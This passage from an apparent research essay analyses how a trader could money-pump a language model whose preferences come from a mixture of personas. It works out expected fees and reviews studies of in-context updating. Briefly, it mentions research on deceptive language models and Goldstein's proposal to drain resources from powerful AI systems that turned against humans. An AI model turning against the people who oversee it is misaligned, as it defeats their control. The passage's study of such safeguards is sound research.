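Before the first offer, the held item is equally likely to be at the top, middle or bottom of the persona's ranking. The model accepts unless the item is at the top, so it accepts with probability 2/3. After that offer, the model holds its middle item if it started with its bottom one, and its top item otherwise. Then, with probability r, it draws a new persona, which makes the three places equally likely again. Overall, before the second offer, the held item is at the bottom with probability r/3 and in the middle with probability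 (1 − r)/3 + r/3 = 1/3, so the model accepts with probability (1 + r)/3.

Repeating the step once more gives the third row of the table, and further repetition changes nothing.

| Offer | Bottom | Middle | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2nd | r/3 | 1/3 | (1 + r)/3 |
| 3rd and later | r/3 | r(2 − r)/3 | r(3 − r)/3 |

The long-run rate is thus r(3 − r)/3 fees per offer. For T offers, with T at least 2, the expected total is

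2/3 + (1 + r)/3 + (T − 2) · r(3 − r)/3.

| r | Fees per offer in the long run | Offers per lap in the long run | Expected fees in 30 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no laps | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 301 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 61 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 31 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.187 | 16 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 4.5 | 20.0 |

At r = 0.01, a trader with 30 offers would do little better than with a fully persistent persona. At r = 0.1, the trader would collect 3.7 fees on average, and the model would have about a 69 percent chance of completing at least one lap. The model can pay at most two fees after its last full lap, so on average at least 1.7 of the 3.7 are pure loss.

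When r is small, the rate is almost exactly r, because the model pays about one fee per redraw on average. A persona that lasts a long time reaches its top item and stops paying. The next draw is equally likely to produce the same persona, which pays nothing more, one that ranks the held item in the middle, which pays once, or one that ranks it at the bottom, which pays twice. The average is therefore one fee. Each new persona buys its way up from its starting item, just as the first persona does in an episode with full persistence. The trader exploits the fact that the new persona starts from an item another persona paid for.

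The correction for larger r arises because some personas are redrawn before they reach the top of their ranking. A persona that starts at the bottom needs two offers to get there, and with probability r the model redraws before the second. A persona therefore pays an average of 2/3 + (1 − r)/3 = 1 − r/3 fees during its stay. New stays begin at a rate of r per offer, so the average loss per offer is r(3 − r)/3 fees, as before.

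Some redraws produce no visible change. In this example, one redraw in three returns the same persona, so visible changes happen at a rate of 2r/3, and each one corresponds to 1.5 fees. A researcher who used the rate of visible changes as r would underestimate r by a third.

*Random Utility, Repeated Choice, and Consumption Dependence* (Turansick, 2023) describes a more general model, in which an agent chooses by its current ranking and then draws its next one from a distribution that may depend on both the current ranking and the item chosen. The redraw model is the simple case in which the choice has no influence on the next ranking. In that case, Turansick notes, the long-run mix of rankings doesn't depend on which items are available. In the redraw model it doesn't depend on r either, as long as r is above zero, so the same pooled choices can occur with any of the losses in the table.

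If choices influence the next ranking, the loss could rise or fall. Turansick gives the example of habit formation, where choosing an item makes the agent more likely to favour it next time. A model like that would switch less often and pay less. A taste for variety would increase the loss, and an agent that always tired of what it had just bought could accept every offer.

### Is a small loss still exploitation?

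The size of the loss doesn't matter to the philosophical argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers the objection that the losses from a money pump may be negligible, and replies, following Frederic Schick, that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough. It also describes a pump in which an agent with fixed cyclic preferences pays over a million dollars in one go, provided that adding a small sum to the less preferred item doesn't change those preferences.

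The size of the loss matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to let a model trade. In *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum measure how serious a consumer's inconsistencies are by how much money someone could extract by exploiting them. In data on household food spending, they found many violations, but the extractable sums were mostly small. The expected total loss in the redraw model is a similar measure, and it is more informative than saying only that a model "can be money-pumped". A model with r = 0.01 and one with r = 1 can both be money-pumped, but the second loses money about 67 times as fast in the long run.

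### A pump without a pooled cycle

A trader can exploit the model with only two items, A and B. Suppose that 90 percent of the personas drawn prefer A to B and the other 10 percent prefer B to A. The pooled choices favour A by nine to one, and two items can't form a preference cycle. The trader always offers whichever item the model doesn't hold.

If the model redraws before every offer, it holds A 90 percent of the time in the long run and gives it up with probability 0.1. It holds B the other 10 percent of the time and gives it up with probability 0.9. The rate is

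0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 2(0.9)(0.1) = 0.18 fees per offer.

A trip from A to B and back costs two fees and takes about 11 offers, nearly all spent waiting for a persona that prefers B. After each offer the model holds the current persona's favourite, so it swaps again only if a redraw brings in a persona of the other type. With partial persistence, the average loss is therefore 0.18r fees per offer.

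Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, describes a smaller version of the same trade. You pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap back, and end up with the banana and two fewer nickels. It isn't obvious that either swap was unreasonable when you made it, although the behaviour looks foolish. Two flatmates with opposite tastes and a joint bank account could lose money the same way, and no one would conclude that either had inconsistent preferences.

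Any two different strict rankings are enough for the two-item pump, because they disagree about at least one pair of items, which a trader can swap back and forth. This fills a gap in Goldstein's argument that two rankings are enough. Goldstein relies on a three-item cycle, in which the model follows one ranking when asked about A and B and about B and C, and the other when asked about A and C. Some pairs of rankings can't produce such a cycle. For example, A-B-C and B-A-C both put C last, so no series of draws from them can go round all three items, but a trader can still swap A and B.

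Even with three items, a trader can earn almost as much without a pooled cycle. For example, there is no pooled cycle when the A-B-C persona has a probability of 60 percent and the other two have 20 percent each. A model that always gives its most likely answer would trade up to A and stop, having paid two fees. But a model that redraws its persona for every offer has acceptance rates of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 round the loop, so a lap takes an average of 1.25 + 1.25 + 2.5 = 5 offers. The trader earns 0.6 fees per offer, compared with 0.67 when the personas are equally likely.

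For small r, the average number of fees per redraw in this family of mixtures is 3(π₁π₂ + π₂π₃ + π₁π₃), where the π's are the probabilities of the three personas. This average is 1 when the probabilities are equal, 0.84 when they are 60, 20 and 20 percent, and zero only when one persona has all the probability. It depends on how often a new persona disagrees with the last one, which can happen even without a pooled cycle.

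A trader still earns more with a third item. With three equally likely personas, swapping only A and B yields 2(2/3)(1/3) ≈ 0.44 fees per offer if the model redraws every time (r = 1), and 0.44r in general. Cycling through all three items yields 0.67 per offer when r = 1 and about r when r is small. The full cycle earns 1.5 times as much when r = 1 and about 2.25 times as much when r is small, because it offers a new persona more swaps that it will pay for.

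How strongly the orderings in a real mixture disagree has to be measured, and the clearest figures come from people. When Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human answers about whom a runaway car should hit, the main ordering had 59 percent of the weight, and an ordering that roughly inverts it had 26 percent. The remaining 15 percent could agree with either one on a given pair. A model that had these weights and redrew its persona for each offer would pay between 0.38 and 0.48 fees per offer on a pair that the two main orderings rank differently. Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering on these dilemmas, so a trader who exploits disagreement between personas would gain nothing from it.

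### Noise around a single ranking

A model with only one ranking can also swap back and forth if its answers are noisy. Its plain choices then resemble those of a persona mixture, but it responds differently when the trader raises the fee.

*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) gives the standard names for the two kinds of randomness. A Fechnerian model adds independent noise to a single ordering, while a random expected utility model has a random utility function, which is closer to a persona mixture.

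Sampling from a language model has an exact Fechnerian form when the answer is a single token. The model gives every token a score, called a logit, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that sampling from these probabilities is equivalent to adding independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to each score and taking the highest total. The temperature sets the size of the noise.

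If utility counts money linearly and the scores are proportional to utility, the chance of accepting a swap is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(d − f)/s</sup>),

where d is how much more the offered item is worth than the held one, f is the fee, and s is the scale of the noise in money. The chance falls steadily as the fee rises. For a persona mixture without noise, it stays flat until the fee reaches what some persona is willing to pay, and then it drops.

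Both accounts can predict the same choices when there is no fee. In one model, a single ranking values A above B by ln 9 (about 2.2) units of noise, so the model picks A 90 percent of the time. The other model draws a new persona before every offer; 90 percent of draws value A above B by 10 units, and 10 percent value B above A by the same amount. The trader offers to swap A and B back and forth, charging a fee for each swap. If the noisy model accepts the two swaps with probabilities a and b, a round trip takes 1/a + 1/b offers on average and costs two fees, which gives its rate of loss.

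| Fee, in units of noise | One noisy ranking: swaps per offer | Money per offer | Two opposed personas: swaps per offer | Money per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.18 | near 0 | 0.18 | near 0 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.0015 | 0.007 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.00003 | 0.0002 | 0.18 | 1.62 |

With a negligible fee, the two models are indistinguishable. At a fee of 5, the personas pay over a hundred times as much as the noisy model. The trader can extract at most about 0.075 units per offer from the noisy model, whatever the fee. That limit would be about 0.28 if the noisy model valued A and B equally, which is the best case for the trader.

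Noise helps the trader because the software draws it anew for every answer, even when the persona stays the same. A persona that lasts through the whole episode but answers noisily will keep paying small fees, so persistence protects against large losses much better than against small ones. The result of exactly one fee at r = 0 holds only for personas that always answer according to their rankings.

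The contrast between ordinary noise and opposed personas is less clear in theory than in the table. In *Random Quasi-Linear Utility*, Yang and Kopylov treat both accounts as special cases of one model, in which an agent draws a utility function at random and money enters it linearly. In this model, the share of offers accepted at a given fee is the share of draws that value the swap at more than the fee. Such large values are rare under ordinary noise and common under opposed personas, but noise with a wide enough spread would look like personas.

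The exact match between sampling and Gumbel noise doesn't settle which account is right for a given model either. The match holds for one prompt at a time, and any pair of probabilities other than 0 and 1 can be written as scores plus noise, so a mixture of personas would also produce a gap of ln 9 between the scores for A and B. To tell the accounts apart, we need to see how the gap changes when the prompt mentions a higher fee. The steady fall in the gap depends on Buchanan and Foster's further assumption that scores are proportional to utility.

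Some noise may not depend on the fee. Chawla and colleagues included a coin-flip chance, α, in their fitted model because language models sometimes refuse to decide and say they are choosing arbitrarily. If a model did this with paid swaps, it would accept with probability at least α/2 however high the fee. They estimated α from comparisons without fees, so it may well shrink when swaps carry a fee. Even so, a single accepted offer at a high price doesn't prove that the model sampled a persona that preferred the item.

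Some evidence comes from financial choices. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between assets with different expected returns and risks. The models almost always rejected an asset that was worse in both respects, which a model that often answered by coin flip would not do. Their choices were also transitive or very nearly so. The strength of their preferences shifted with an option's position in the menu or when the researchers added a clearly inferior third asset, but these shifts affected actual choices only when a model was nearly indifferent. This suggests that a trader in that market could hope for little more than small fees on close calls. The study provides little evidence about goods over which a model's personas might hold strongly opposed views, since return and risk leave less room for such disagreement.

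### Personas that see the next offer coming

So far each persona has treated the current offer as the last. A persona that plans ahead would account for being replaced, which can reduce the loss considerably.

In the two-item case, suppose everyone knows how many offers remain and only the item held at the end matters. A persona that prefers A is holding B, and one more offer will follow the current one. If it buys A now, the next persona may pay to swap back to B. If it waits, the next persona will buy A if it prefers A. Either way, the model ends up with the item the last persona prefers, so buying now can only add fees. A far-sighted persona therefore refuses, as does every earlier one, and the trader gets at most one fee, at the final offer.

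This depends on the item being of no use in the meantime. If A and B are two computing services that a model needs for its work, a persona may reasonably pay for the one it prefers while it is in charge, even if its successor will undo the choice. Doody discusses a related bet on a game show, where you have to attach a $50 voucher to one of two holidays before choosing between them, and you may change your mind in between. Attaching it to the holiday you now prefer is reasonable as long as the chance that you will change your mind is no more than one half, even though you will sometimes lose the voucher.

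A persona that foresees a redraw may also pay the trader to stop trading. Suppose that a persona holds its favourite, A, and knows that a redraw and one more offer are coming. There is a 10 percent chance that its successor will pay a fee to swap A for B. If the persona values A at 20 fees more than B, its expected loss is 0.1 · (20 + 1) = 2.1 fees, so it would pay up to that much to end the trading at once and keep what it already has. This resembles the upfront pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*, except that the agent there guards against its own fixed preferences rather than a successor's.

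Settling all the offers together is a more reliable defence. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) argues that a logically competent agent who prefers being better off can be exploited only if it is "disunified", that is, if it decides on the offers one by one instead of jointly, and that foresight alone doesn't protect such an agent. A model that redraws its persona between offers is literally disunified. But if the trader sets out the whole schedule in advance and the model commits to a complete plan in a single answer, one persona chooses the plan. That persona will choose the cheapest route to an item it wants, pay at most two fees in the three-item example, and never complete a lap, even if r = 1.

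## How the conversation record can keep one persona in place

A model whose earlier choices are in its context can avoid the pump without planning ahead. Suppose it never settles on a persona, but for each offer computes each persona's probability given the choices already in the conversation, and samples its answer accordingly. It will then trade exactly like a model that drew one persona at the start and kept it. In the three-persona example, it pays one fee on average, however many offers the trader makes.

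This model samples again for every answer, as the redraw model does with r = 1, but it uses the earlier choices as evidence about which persona is choosing. A redraw samples from the original mixture regardless of those choices.

### Why updating is equivalent to drawing once

Write x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on for the model's choices, π<sub>k</sub> for the probability of persona k at the start, and P<sub>k</sub>(x) for the chance that persona k makes choice x when the trader asks for it. If the model draws one persona and keeps it, the probability of a series of n choices is a weighted sum over personas:

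P(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> · P<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) · … · P<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>).

Now suppose the model draws no persona. It makes its first choice with probability P(x<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> P<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>). It then revises the persona probabilities by Bayes' rule: it multiplies each one by the chance that this persona would have made that choice, and rescales so that they add up to 1. The new probability of persona k is

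π<sub>k</sub> P<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) / P(x<sub>1</sub>).

The model uses these new probabilities for its second choice, so the probability of both choices is

P(x<sub>1</sub>) · Σ<sub>k</sub> [π<sub>k</sub> P<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) / P(x<sub>1</sub>)] · P<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> P<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) P<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>).

P(x<sub>1</sub>) cancels, which leaves the formula for a single persona drawn at the start. The same cancellation happens at every later choice. The trader's offers don't affect it, because the trader sees the choices but not the persona.

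In the three-persona example, the model starts with C, and the persona probabilities change like this as long as it keeps accepting:

| Offer | A-B-C | B-C-A | C-A-B | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B for C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A for B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C for A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the model trades C for B, it rules out C-A-B, the only persona that would have kept C. When it then trades B for A, it rules out B-C-A, which leaves only A-B-C. That persona ranks A first, so the model refuses the third offer and every repetition of it. The model pays the first fee with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, so the expected payment is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 fee, the same as under full persistence.

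Refusals rule out rankings just as acceptances do. If the model refuses the first offer, only the ranking C-A-B remains possible, and the trader gets nothing. If the model accepts the first offer and refuses the second, only B-C-A remains possible, and the model keeps B.

No mixture of consistent personas that make no mistakes can complete a lap in this way. Each choice the model makes must have a positive probability under at least one persona that also agreed with every earlier choice. A persona that agreed with every swap in a lap would have a cyclic ranking, which no consistent persona has.

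### No persona before the first answer

With a fixed prompt, a persona can't be chosen by a hidden draw at the start of a conversation. A language model's computation depends on its weights and the text it has read, and chance enters only when the software draws the next token. Until the first token is drawn, two conversations that open with the same prompt are in the same state, apart from tiny rounding differences. If one ends up with the A-B-C persona and the other with C-A-B, the difference must have come from something the model wrote, either an answer or some reasoning before it.

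Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against a mistake he calls "deferred commitment". People who study deception in language models sometimes ask a model to choose something secretly, question it later, and take its report as evidence of what it had chosen. Shkolnikov told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose secretly among ten options and to reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When he later asked the models what they had chosen, their answers were spread over the ten options and changed when he asked again.

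When the prompt stated a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9 percent of the answer probability. When the software sampled a choice and Shkolnikov left it in the transcript, the models' later preference matched it in about 99 percent of cases. Their explanations matched it too, although the choice was random.

Someone reading the log of a trading session can make the same mistake. A model might take two swaps, refuse the third, and explain that it has always liked A best. This explanation doesn't show that the model had a favourite when trading began, since its first two choices may have singled out the A-B-C persona. If the trader then wiped the conversation and offered C for A in a new one, the model would accept with probability 2/3.

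### Goldstein's pump in separate contexts and in one

As the previous section explained, Goldstein's pump works on a model that always gives its most likely answer. It keeps the record from the model: each question goes into a separate context, meaning the text that the model has in front of it when it answers. The prompt tells the model that it can perform one of two actions and asks which it would prefer. The four rankings contribute to the three links of the cycle as follows:

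| Ranking | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B-C-A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C-A-B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C-B-A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At one point, Goldstein writes that the rankings that favour A over B have a total probability of 0.8 and the rest 0.2, but the probabilities of the four rankings add up to 0.6 and 0.4.

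The argument assumes what Goldstein calls semantic coherence, which in this example means that the model's answers about every pair come from the same probabilities over rankings. Wasson and colleagues tested this fixed mixture on moral judgments, and most of their data ruled it out.

Goldstein considers how a model might escape exploitation by giving up semantic coherence. It could first choose between A and B and between B and C, then make its choice between A and C fit those answers, even in a separate context. Goldstein objects that training rewards accurate text prediction, and this would make the model worse at it. The objection is weaker for post-trained assistants, because post-training rewards the answers developers want, which could include consistent ones.

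When the offers all come in one conversation, the model starts with C and still gives its most likely answer every time. It accepts B for C, since the rankings that prefer B have a total probability of 0.6. This leaves A-B-C with probability 2/3 and B-C-A with 1/3, so it accepts A for B as well. Only A-B-C is then left, so the model refuses C for A. It stops for good after paying fees on two trades. If it had started with A or B, it would have stopped after one trade.

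Sampling would cost less here. Starting from C, a model that samples and updates pays two fees with probability 0.4 and one fee with probability 0.2, for an average of one fee. Neither way of answering can lead the model through a full cycle of trades back to C.

Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. The agent of the model would have one set of beliefs and desires behind all the model's answers to separate prompts. The agent of the context forms during one conversation, as each answer constrains the next, and lasts only until the conversation ends. A preference cycle found by pooling answers to separate prompts is a problem for the agent of the model but not for the agent of the context. The money-pump result therefore doesn't rule out coherent agents that last for one conversation, even on Goldstein's own account.

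Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for evidence of both kinds. They collected 16 different judgments and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains. In one domain, the models had to decide whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single number per case, representing a degree of belief, was enough to predict held-out answers. The predictions put the answers in the right order in 80 to 95 percent of comparisons between cases. The answers were more coherent across prompts than one would expect from Goldstein's argument.

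Smolin and Wilder also let models reason for a while, split the conversation into several branches, and elicited beliefs separately in each. Beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so they conclude that it sometimes makes sense to attribute a belief to one running instance rather than to the model. However, they studied factual beliefs, and a model could have consistent beliefs about kidney disease while enacting personas with different preferences.

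Goldstein compares the agent of the context to a resolute chooser, someone who sticks to a decision even when they later prefer something else. A resolute chooser with cyclic preferences who has picked A over B and B over C will keep A when offered C, despite preferring C. Goldstein leaves open whether a model in one conversation is a resolute chooser with cyclic preferences, or whether its first choices give it coherent desires.

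The two possibilities lead to different payments. Starting from C, a resolute chooser with a fixed cycle always takes the first two swaps and then stops, so it pays two fees. The updating model in the three-persona example pays zero, one or two fees, each with probability 1/3. The resolute chooser would also fail the mixture test, because in separate conversations it would follow each preference in the cycle nearly every time.

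The distinction matters for Goldstein's safety proposal, which is that people might use money pumps to take resources away from powerful AI systems that turned against humans. Goldstein suggests keeping conversations short, since a model's preferences could become fixed as a conversation goes on. But in the three-persona example, two accepted swaps are enough to fix them, so the conversation would have to end before the first lap of swaps was complete.

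### Repeating an answer and carrying a ranking forward

A model that sticks to its earlier answers can still be exploited. Suppose it draws a new persona for each new question but repeats its earlier answer whenever a question comes up again, so that every refusal or acceptance is permanent. With probability (2/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 30 percent, the model accepts all three swaps of the first lap. These are the only offers the trader can make, so the model accepts every later offer too and pays fees faster than a model with no memory.

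The table compares this with other ways of using the record in the three-persona example. The chances for the second and third offers assume that the model accepted every earlier offer.

| What the model does with the record | 1st offer | 2nd offer | 3rd offer | Expected fees in 30 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 20.0 |
| Repeats earlier answers | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9.4 |
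| Repeats them and avoids cycles | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Updates the persona probabilities | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.0 |

The model in the third row has no persona in any useful sense. It answers new questions independently, but refuses swaps that would contradict the order implied by its earlier choices. This protects it almost as well as updating does. The important difference for the trader is between the second and third rows, where the model begins to connect its answers to different questions. Shkolnikov's 99 percent figure concerns a choice already in the transcript, so we can't use it to distinguish these rows.

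### How well models use the record

The conversation record can hold one persona in place only if the earlier choices stay visible, the model draws the right conclusions from them, and the personas choose with little noise. The operator largely controls whether the choices stay visible. A program that sends each offer as a new prompt removes the record, and one that shortens a long history may remove the choices that identify the persona.

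Noise preserves the equivalence with a single draw but weakens the protection. Suppose that each persona makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time. After two accepted swaps, the A-B-C persona has a probability of about 82 percent instead of 100, and the model accepts the third swap with a probability of about 25 percent. Overall, the model has an 8 percent chance of accepting the first three offers, compared with zero without noise and about 25 percent for an equally noisy model that ignores the record. If the model that uses the record counts each earlier choice as only half as much evidence as it should, its chance of accepting the third swap after accepting the first two rises to 42 percent.

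There is a theoretical reason to expect roughly correct updating. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) discusses transformers, the networks behind most current language models, trained on sequences that are each generated entirely by one hidden source, drawn at random. The best possible predictor of such data weighs the possible sources by how well they fit the text so far, which is a more general form of the persona calculation. A transformer matches this predictor exactly only with unlimited data and capacity and perfect training.

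Much ordinary text loosely fits this description, since one author often writes a whole document. The result doesn't cover post-training, which has a different aim. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) and similar work extend the Bayesian account to large models in practical use.

Text in the prompt can bring out a character. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that made an assistant without further training by placing fourteen example conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Gilg and colleagues found a pattern in their models' internal activity that tracks preferences over tasks as the prompt changes, so a prompt can shift many preferences together. But fourteen conversations are much stronger evidence about a character than one choice between two items.

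Researchers have tested more directly whether models update as Bayes' rule requires. Much of this work concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. One test is whether a model's own answers leave its predictions unchanged on average, as they should, because they contain no new information about the world. This is called the martingale property.

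The three-persona model picks A over B with probability 2/3, and asking it about B and C first doesn't change that overall probability. It picks B over C two thirds of the time, after which its chance of picking A over B is 1/2. It picks C the other third of the time, after which the chance is 1. The average is 2/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1 = 2/3.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied checks of this kind to older models, including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had the models continue random sequences, such as 50 tosses of a biased coin. Most models passed when they generated 25 more tosses, though GPT-4 often didn't, and failures were more common when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

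*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question repeatedly, adding each new answer to the prompt. In their main illustration, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt first removed most of the drift. The early instability also lowered accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama scored 50 percent when it answered repeatedly without these starting answers, and 78 percent with them or when it answered just once.

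This finding weakens the case that the conversation record will protect a model, because three swaps complete a cycle of trades and the drift is worst in the first few answers. But unlike an offer to trade, the prompt in these experiments invited varied answers by giving a mixed list of letters as an example. Kim and colleagues also point out that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

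Neither study shows that a trader could lead a model through a full cycle of swaps. A model can give the wrong relative weights to the personas that fit its earlier choices and still refuse the third swap, as long as it gives almost no weight to the personas those choices rule out. Tests that use coin tosses or repeated questions also can't show whether a choice about one pair of options affects a choice about another.

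*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) comes closer to that. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to a different question about chess. He did this for 3,600 pairs of questions in 22 open-weight models. The main prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey, so a model that updated correctly would treat the first answer as evidence about that adult. Switching the first answer changed the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in all but one model. The average change was 71 points in the exception, a very small model.

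In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for most pairs of questions. The models could be updating correctly, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. Armstrong's other results are harder to explain this way. Nearly all of the effect depended on a single direction in the network's internal activity, and that direction was the same for activities, foods, animals and social groups. When Armstrong removed it, at most 17 percent of the effect remained. Whether the first answer made a second "Yes" more or less likely depended mainly on the second question.

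In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the answers moved together in 12 percent of pairs under the survey prompt and 81 percent under an assistant prompt. A reversal this large looks more like a general tendency to favor or avoid "yes" than an inference about who is answering, although different people may connect their opinions differently.

Armstrong inserted the first answers instead of letting the models generate them, and the questions asked for one-word judgments, not choices between goods. The models had at most about 73 billion parameters, and Armstrong turned off reasoning where it was optional. Stronger models that reason before they trade may well do better. Still, the results are a reason for caution with offers worded as yes-or-no questions. If accepting two offers made a model less likely to say "yes" to the next, it would look like a persona that has reached its favourite item. If it made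 the model more likely to say "yes", the result would look like a money pump.

In the three-persona example, the second offer is a better test than the third of whether a model has updated its persona probabilities. Only a model that has updated them will accept the second offer less often than it would in a fresh conversation, with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3. The third offer is a weaker test because a model that merely avoids contradictions will also refuse it.

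## Measuring how long a persona lasts in conversations and agentic episodes

To estimate the redraw rate r, a researcher can ask a model about the same pair of options twice in one episode and count how often the answers disagree. The researcher can also ask about all three pairs in one episode and count cycles. Both tests need controls, because noise can look like a change of persona, and copying an earlier answer can look like a persona persisting. Most published work on "persona drift" measures style, stated opinions or internal activity, so it gives only indirect evidence about r.

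### Asking about the same pair twice

Let p be the pooled share of A over B, and suppose for now that personas make no mistakes. If one persona answers both times, the answers agree. If the model redraws its persona in between, the answers are independent. They then disagree with probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). Write q for the chance of at least one redraw between the two questions, and D for the share of episodes in which the answers disagree. Then

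q = D / (2p(1 − p)).

Suppose p is 0.6 and the answers disagree in 12 percent of episodes. Then q = 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. If five steps separate the questions and a redraw is equally likely at each step, (1 − r)<sup>5</sup> = 0.75, so r is about 0.056. At that rate, the loss formula for the three-persona example predicts about 6.4 fees in 100 offers, compared with 66.7 if the model redraws every time.

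With 200 episodes, sampling error alone leaves q between about 0.16 and 0.34, which corresponds to between 4.2 and 8.7 fees. Pairs that split the pooled choices nearly evenly work best, because if p is 0.95, even a model that redraws its persona every time will contradict itself in only 9.5 percent of episodes.

The same data can show whether the model is redrawing personas from a fixed mixture. Such redraws should produce as many switches from A to B as from B to A, or 6 percent each in the example. If nearly all the switches go one way, something in the episode has changed the mixture. A one-way change is much less useful to a trader, because a model that comes to prefer B will pay once to swap A for B, but the trader can't sell A back until the preference reverses.

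Another check is to vary the gap between the questions. If r is 0.056, disagreement should be about 3 percent after one step, 12 percent after five and 33 percent after twenty, and it should level off at 48 percent. If disagreement is 12 percent after both one step and twenty steps, the model is probably noisy, or it changed once near the start.

### Asking about all three pairs

In the three-persona example, a model that redraws before every question gives cyclic answers in a third of episodes. The chance of the majority cycle is (2/3)<sup>3</sup> = 8/27, and that of the reverse cycle is (1/3)<sup>3</sup> = 1/27. A model that keeps one persona throughout an episode never gives a cycle, even though its pooled shares are the same.

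For rates in between, suppose the model redraws with probability r before the second question and again before the third. With no redraw there is no cycle. With exactly one redraw, one persona answers two of the questions and another answers the third. They produce a cycle only if the first persona agrees with both majorities, which has probability 1/3, and the other agrees with the remaining one, which has probability 2/3. The chance of a cycle is therefore 2/9. With two redraws it is 1/3. Altogether,

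P(cycle) = 2r(1 − r) · 2/9 + r<sup>2</sup> · 1/3 = r(4 − r)/9.

This is 33 percent at r = 1, 19 percent at r = 0.5 and 2.5 percent at r = 0.056. The test therefore detects frequent redraws well but measures rare ones poorly, unless several steps separate the questions.

A model can also avoid cycles without having a persona, by answering each question independently unless its earlier answers already imply the answer. To detect this, the researcher should record which rankings the answers imply. In the example, a model that keeps one persona throughout an episode produces only A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If the questions come in the order A or B, B or C, C or A, a model that only avoids contradictions will produce one of the other three rankings in 26 percent of episodes. It will also pick C over A only 41 percent of the time, compared with the pooled share of 67 percent.

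### Separating a change of persona from noise

Wasson and colleagues note that a persona with one fixed ranking may still make occasional errors. A persona that errs in 6.4 percent of its answers will disagree with itself 12 percent of the time, so noise alone could explain all of the earlier result.

The researcher therefore needs a baseline, D<sub>0</sub>, from episodes in which the second question follows the first immediately. If no redraw can happen in that short gap, D<sub>0</sub> measures noise, and the estimate becomes

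q = (D − D<sub>0</sub>) / (2p(1 − p) − D<sub>0</sub>).

With a baseline of 5 percent, q falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and r from 0.056 to 0.035.

It also helps to see whether the whole ranking shifts together. In the three-persona example, any two personas disagree about exactly two of the three pairs. Suppose a researcher asks about all three pairs early in an episode and again later, and the answer to each pair changes in 12 percent of episodes. The two explanations predict very different patterns:

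| Cause of the changes | One answer changes | Two answers change | All three change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New persona, no noise | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Independent noise, same persona | 28% | 4% | 0.2% |

With more items, the researcher could fit several orderings to the data, as Chawla and colleagues did, and check whether later answers match a different ordering from earlier ones. A change that affects only one item, as with Denver in their city rankings, suggests confusion about that item. Chawla and colleagues propose validating their orderings by looking for matching themes in the model's written reasoning or matching patterns in its internal activity. Either method would also help show that a persona has changed.

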